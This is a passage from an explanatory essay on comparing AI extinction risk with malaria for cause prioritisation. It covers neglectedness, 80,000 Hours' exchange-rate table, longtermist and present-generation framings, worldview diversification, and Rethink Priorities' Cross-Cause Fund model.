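AI may also protect people from some of the same disasters. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends using it to screen DNA orders and to detect outbreaks early by combining data from clinics, wastewater and the air. AI can help attackers break into computer systems, but it can also find intruders. An assessor should subtract these protective effects from the risk AI adds.

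The 3% pandemic risk in the example could result from two opposing effects of AI. Suppose misuse of AI adds 2.5 percentage points to the original 1%, while better detection and treatment remove 0.5. A world without advanced AI would avoid the misuse but lose the protection, so its pandemic risk would be 2 points lower. Takeover would also be impossible, so its total risk would be 7 points lower.

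A world with safe AI would have slightly less risk. Preventing takeover and misuse while keeping AI's protection would remove 7.5 percentage points, leaving a pandemic risk of 0.5%. As with AI's other benefits, losing this protection is a reason against banning or pausing AI, but not against making it safe.

The protection AI could offer depends on which risks it could reduce. On Ord's estimates, eliminating all natural risks would reduce total risk this century by only about 0.01 percentage points. The same estimates imply a background risk of about 7.4%. If safe AI halved that, it would remove 3.7 points of risk, or about 3.3 after allowing for a 10% chance that AI itself causes a catastrophe first. That would offset about a third of the direct risk from AI. The halving is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether AI will reduce the background risk or raise it.

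Work on other dangers can also protect people from AI. Vermeer suggests reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, because these measures would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI was involved. If an assessment includes the disasters these measures would prevent in the scale of the AI problem, it should also include the measures under solvability.

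### Using the same boundary for neglectedness

The spending figure also has to cover the same risks as the scale figure. Suppose the world spends $200 million a year on preventing AI takeover and $1 billion on preventing engineered pandemics, and that doubling either budget would remove 10% of the risk it addresses.

An extra $10 million for takeover research increases its $200 million budget by 5%, so it removes 0.5% of the 5-point risk, or 0.025 percentage points. An assessor who uses AI's full scale of 7 points but still counts only that budget gets 0.035 percentage points, which is 40% too high because research on preventing takeover does nothing about people who misuse AI to cause pandemics.

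The error can be much larger for the overlap. Suppose $20 million a year goes to specialists in AI-enabled pandemics. An extra $10 million would increase their budget by half and appear to remove 5% of the 2-point risk, or 0.1 percentage points. But if the $1 billion spent on pandemics in general also reduces the risk from AI-enabled ones, the relevant budget is $1.02 billion. The extra $10 million then adds about 1% to that budget and removes only about 0.002 points, roughly a fiftieth as much.

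The larger figure could be right if the specialists do something that general biosecurity work can't, such as stopping AI models from giving dangerous advice. Even then, the assessor should count only the part of the 2 points that the specialists' methods could remove.

Ord's main warning about risk factors is that work on them may be much less neglected than work on particular risks. If the scale of the AI problem includes AI's effect on war, then diplomats and arms-control negotiators are already working on the problem, as well as AI safety researchers. Ord adds that almost everything has some effect on a factor as broad as war, so one person's contribution to reducing it may be very small.

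## Comparing problems measured in different units

Malaria's burden is measured in healthy years lost per year, while an estimate of AI risk starts as a probability. To compare the two problems, an assessor has to decide how many healthy years are worth as much as a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction. The answer depends mainly on whose lives count and how long humanity would otherwise last, so it can't be worked out from health data.

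### A table of equivalents

80,000 Hours includes a table of exchange rates in its framework for comparing problems. Each row lists achievements that 80,000 Hours judges about equally valuable, and a two-point difference in score means a tenfold difference in value. These are the top four rows.

| Score | Cut in extinction risk | Extra world output per year | Extra income per year for the poorest 2 billion people | Healthy years saved each year | Example |
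|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 points | – | – | – | Remove the risk of nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1 point | $100 trillion | $3 trillion | 1 billion QALYs | End extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1 points | $10 trillion | $300 billion | 100 million QALYs | Cure cancer |
| 10 | 0.01 points | $1 trillion | $30 billion | 10 million QALYs | Raise aid by a third and give it as cash |

The first column of equivalents also covers increases in the expected value of the future, so work that makes the future better without reducing extinction risk can get a score. The money columns imply that a healthy year is worth $100,000 of world output, or $3,000 if the money goes to the poorest 2 billion people. A dollar therefore counts about 33 times as much when it goes to them.

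On this scale, malaria scores 11.4 for its 52 million lost years. A 5% extinction risk from AI scores 15.4, which makes AI about 100 times as large a problem as malaria. Using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, AI scores 13.2 and is about seven times as large.

Much of that lead comes from the choice of column. 80,000 Hours advises using the column where the effect is largest when a problem fits several. Measured in life years lost by people alive now, a catastrophe with a 0.38% chance of happening over the next 20 years is about as large a problem as malaria, so the two get the same score in the health column. The same catastrophe scores seven times higher in the extinction column.

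80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between columns "extremely uncertain" and very sensitive to people's values. It set the rates using its own judgement and doesn't fully explain its reasoning. It also warns that the choice of yardsticks doesn't fully reflect its current thinking, though it stands by the general approach. Comparisons within a single column, such as cancer against malaria, are much more reliable.

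### Testing the exchange rate

People alive now have about 267 billion life years left, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save them about 2.7 billion life years on average. This is a one-time gain, but the table equates it with 1 billion healthy years *every year*. If the gain from ending extreme poverty lasted a century, it would total 100 billion healthy years, about 37 times what people alive now would gain from the one-point cut. The benefit to people alive now therefore can't justify the table's rate.

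The rate makes more sense if future people count. If one point is worth 100 billion life years, the whole future is worth 10 trillion, or about 12 centuries at today's population. The constant-risk model gives roughly the same value for a background risk of 7.4% a century, the figure implied by Ord's estimates. If the background risk were 0.1% a century, one point would be worth 8.2 trillion life years, 82 times the table's rate. With Bostrom's billion-year future, it would be worth 100,000 times that rate.

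A longtermist could therefore call the table cautious, but 80,000 Hours has reasons to be cautious about very large ratios. It scores some problems as 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but doesn't believe the real differences are that large. A very high score may come from a mistake, and work on problems that don't seem pressing could prove useful in unexpected ways.

The result also depends on how long the health benefit lasts. Few people expect extreme poverty or malaria to last for thousands of years if nobody ends them now, so a century is a generous assumption. If ending extreme poverty instead saved 1 billion healthy years every year for as long as humanity existed, a longer future would increase both benefits by the same proportion. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save 1% of all future life, or 82 million life years for each year of the future,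 which is only about a twelfth as much.

### AI and malaria side by side

The next table compares the two problems in life years. The first row covers 20 years and assumes that all of the AI risk falls within that period. The other two rows count all future people and assume that malaria would otherwise continue at its present rate for a century. There is no sign that malaria will disappear soon. According to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026), the world had 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before, and donor funding is shrinking.

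| Framing | Malaria | AI, 0.38% risk | AI, 5% risk | AI risk at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present generation | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 13 billion | 0.39% |
| Longtermist, background risk of 7.4% a century | 5.2 billion | 39 billion | 510 billion | 0.05% |
| Longtermist, background risk of 0.1% a century | 5.2 billion | 3.1 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.0006% |

As in the earlier yearly comparison, the malaria figure in the first row includes children not yet born.

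The estimated size of the AI problem depends most on the risk assumed for later centuries. Lowering that background risk from 7.4% to 0.1% makes the problem 80 times as large, while raising the probability of an AI catastrophe from 0.38% to 5% makes it 13 times as large. But for someone who counts only the present generation, the probability of an AI catastrophe determines which problem ranks higher, because the two are equally large at about 0.39%. For a longtermist, AI ranks higher at both 0.38% and 5%.

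A much lower probability could still change the longtermist ranking. At 0.01%, the upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate, AI would rank below malaria in the first two rows and above it in the third. Doubts about whether the future will be good matter less, because halving the value of the future would only double the break-even risk in the longtermist rows, to 0.1% and 0.0013%.

### Weighting the framings by credence

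Somebody who is unsure which framing is right could average them in the same way as probabilities. Suppose an assessor gives 99% credence to the present-generation framing and 1% to the last row of the table, and puts the AI risk at 0.38%. In billions of life years, the averages are

AI: 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 3,100 ≈ 32

Malaria: 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 5.2 ≈ 1.04

AI now looks about 30 times as large, and 97% of its total comes from a framing the assessor thinks is almost certainly wrong. The framing with the larger numbers accounts for most of the total unless the assessor gives it a tiny probability.

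Karnofsky (2016) describes the same effect in *Worldview Diversification*. If one approach to giving seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% to 10% chance that it is right is enough to favour putting all the money there. Some people think focusing on the far future is best even if the arguments for it are more than 99% likely to be wrong. Karnofsky worries that they leave themselves no realistic possibility of changing their minds.

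Averaging works well for uncertainty about facts. A longtermist who is unsure which of the last two rows to use should average them, because the danger of later centuries is a factual question. Whether the absence of future people is a loss is a question about values, and it is less clear that a life year means the same thing under both answers.

The same difficulty arises with animals. Karnofsky estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared 200 hens from cages. If this made each hen's life 25% better for two years, the dollar produced the equivalent of 100 hen-years, while saving one human life year with bednets cost about $100. The campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets if a hen's year counted the same as a human's, 100 times as much if it counted a hundredth as much, and no good if hens didn't matter. Karnofsky thought the value of a hen's year was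 unlikely to fall in the narrow range where campaigns and bednets would be about equally good.

### Separate budgets

A funder can avoid choosing an exchange rate by giving each approach its own budget. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, calls this worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about values, facts and methods that favours a certain kind of giving.

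Karnofsky originally argued for splitting money among worldviews partly because returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews to choose from, and the first unit does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others. If returns diminish at that rate, putting all the money into the best worldview does 10 units of good, while putting one unit into each does 14.

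On these assumptions, spreading the money is better as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. The longtermist worldview would be that much better if the ratios in the last row of the table also held for good done per dollar.

In his second argument, Karnofsky treats worldviews as people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will fund everyone's best causes. If returns diminish as before, the rich person keeps a tenth of the money and still achieves half of what the full amount would have achieved, while the others get far more than they would have had.

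Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current version of the policy, instead relies mainly on the claim that worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning there is no obvious shared scale for comparing them. It rejects even the value of saving a human life today as a common unit, because some worldviews disagree about what kinds of things matter. Coefficient Giving therefore divides money according to how credible it finds each of four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals.

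Coefficient Giving acknowledges that incommensurability is controversial and that dividing money this way won't maximize impact by any single standard. It also thinks smaller donors, and donors convinced of one worldview, can sensibly focus on a single area.

Comparisons within a worldview can still be strict. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) explains that Open Philanthropy tries to convert the benefits of preventing early death, illness and poverty into one unit, then moves money between areas until the last dollar spent in each does the same amount of good.

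Separate budgets don't completely remove the need for an exchange rate. Suppose the last $1 million of a health budget saves 19,000 healthy years through bednets, and the last $1 million of an AI budget removes 0.000016 percentage points of extinction risk, which matches Rethink Priorities' scenario 4. A funder who sees no reason to move money either way is valuing a one-point reduction in that risk at about 1.2 billion healthy years. That is less than half the healthy years that people alive now would gain from it. Calculating the implied rate shows that the funder needs a good reason for placing such a low value on the reduction, such as more trust in the bednet figure.

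### A working model

Rethink Priorities has built a model that puts these choices into numbers. It uses the model to run its Cross-Cause Fund, which began in May 2026 and gives to other funds working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000.

The model described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* first estimates what each fund achieves in its own units, such as years of chicken suffering prevented. It then converts these results into a common score under each worldview. A human year lived with disability counts as 1, and the weights for everything else depend on the worldview. Life years saved and life years "enabled" (those lived by people born later) have separate weights, so a worldview can count present and future people differently.

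Each worldview also includes a weight for effects in each of six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years away. A period's weight can be lower because the effects may fade, or because nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. In the forum discussion of the launch, Rethink Priorities confirmed that putting any meaningful weight on the last period gives work on catastrophic risks a very large score, other things being equal. For example, in the last row of the AI and malaria table, counting the far future at 0.1% of its full value would add about 3 billion life years to the 1 billion at stake for people alive now.

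The far future doesn't get the whole budget, because the allocation is a compromise between worldviews. Five of the 14 worldviews at launch, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Rethink Priorities says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it favours bargaining methods, which stop one extreme view from dominating.

One such method, Nash bargaining, chooses the split that maximizes the product of the worldviews' gains. Suppose that one worldview, with 90% credence, values only malaria work and another, with 10%, values only AI work. If returns don't diminish and each gain has its worldview's credence as an exponent, the best share x for malaria maximizes

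x^0.9 × (1 − x)^0.1

Bargaining gives 10% to the AI worldview and 90% to its rival. Multiplying the AI worldview's gains by a million would not change this split, because it would only multiply the product that bargaining maximizes by a constant. Maximizing a credence-weighted average would instead give everything to AI once its gains were more than nine times its rival's. Bargaining keeps large numbers from dominating, but only by ignoring how much is at stake. That seems reasonable for disputes about values but not for disputes about facts.

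The choice between such methods can matter more than the moral views. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, held a set of beliefs fixed and changed only the method for combining them. Depending on the method, at least 75% of the money could go to any one of global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risks. Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, thinks the evidence for any one method is weak. The model therefore averages the results of six methods, weighting each by how much Rethink Priorities trusts it.

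Many of the inputs are also rough. The model largely assumes a time of perils, which favours work on extinction risks. At launch it cut the estimated effectiveness of all work outside AI by 40%, because AI might end or transform the world before that work had an effect. Davis chose this figure after informally asking several people. Rethink Priorities found that even a 90% cut wouldn't give AI much more money, because diminishing returns and attitudes to risk also affect the split.

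The launch allocation gave 46% to animal welfare. One reader objected that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animals and that no one on the team seemed to specialize in global health. Davis replied that no organization in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, which is why Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions. Its Donor Compass tool lets donors replace those assumptions with their own.

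### Reporting both results

A researcher estimating scale can report the results under both framings and let the reader choose between them. If both results rank the problems in the same order, the reader doesn't have to settle the moral question first. At a 5% risk, for example, AI is a larger problem than malaria in every row of the table. If the rankings differ, the reader can see that the disagreement is about values or about later centuries, and the break-even risk shows how far the probability would have to move for the two problems to be equal in scale.

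Someone who controls a budget eventually has to decide how to spend it. Rethink Priorities makes this point about its own allocation, saying that a range would be more candid but wouldn't determine how to split a donation. It seems best to keep the results separate while estimating scale, and to combine them only when allocating money.

### What a usable estimate states

Other people can use an estimate of scale only if they know what went into it. The example gives the details behind the AI figures in the first and last rows of the comparison with malaria.

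| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes human extinction. Takeovers that leave survivors don't count. |
| Period | The next 20 years. |
| Baseline | Safety work continues at its present level. Solving the problem means having the same AI without the risk. |
| Population counted | 8.2 billion people with 32.5 years left each. A second figure adds future people, with a background risk of 0.1% a century. |
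| Benefits of AI | People have ordinary lifespans, with no life extension from AI. |
| Overlap | The figure includes extinction through AI-enabled pandemics, which an estimate for pandemics may count too. |
| Range | At risks of 0.38% to 5%, 1 to 13 billion life years for people alive now and 3.1 to 41 trillion with future people. |

Writing these details down exposes mismatches. The 5% covers severe disempowerment as well as the extinction named in the first row. The 0.38% is a forecast for the period up to 2100, so using it for the next 20 years assumes that the danger comes early. Neither forecast was conditional on safety work staying at its present level.

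The overlap deserves particular care when a funder compares several catastrophic risks. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities is less confident in its split between catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of its allocation, because the split depends on how much of the total risk comes from each source.

Estimating the good done per dollar requires multiplying by a single number, so a range should also come with a mean. With equal credence in 0.38% and 5%, the mean risk is 2.69%, and the expected loss for people alive now is about 7.2 billion life years.
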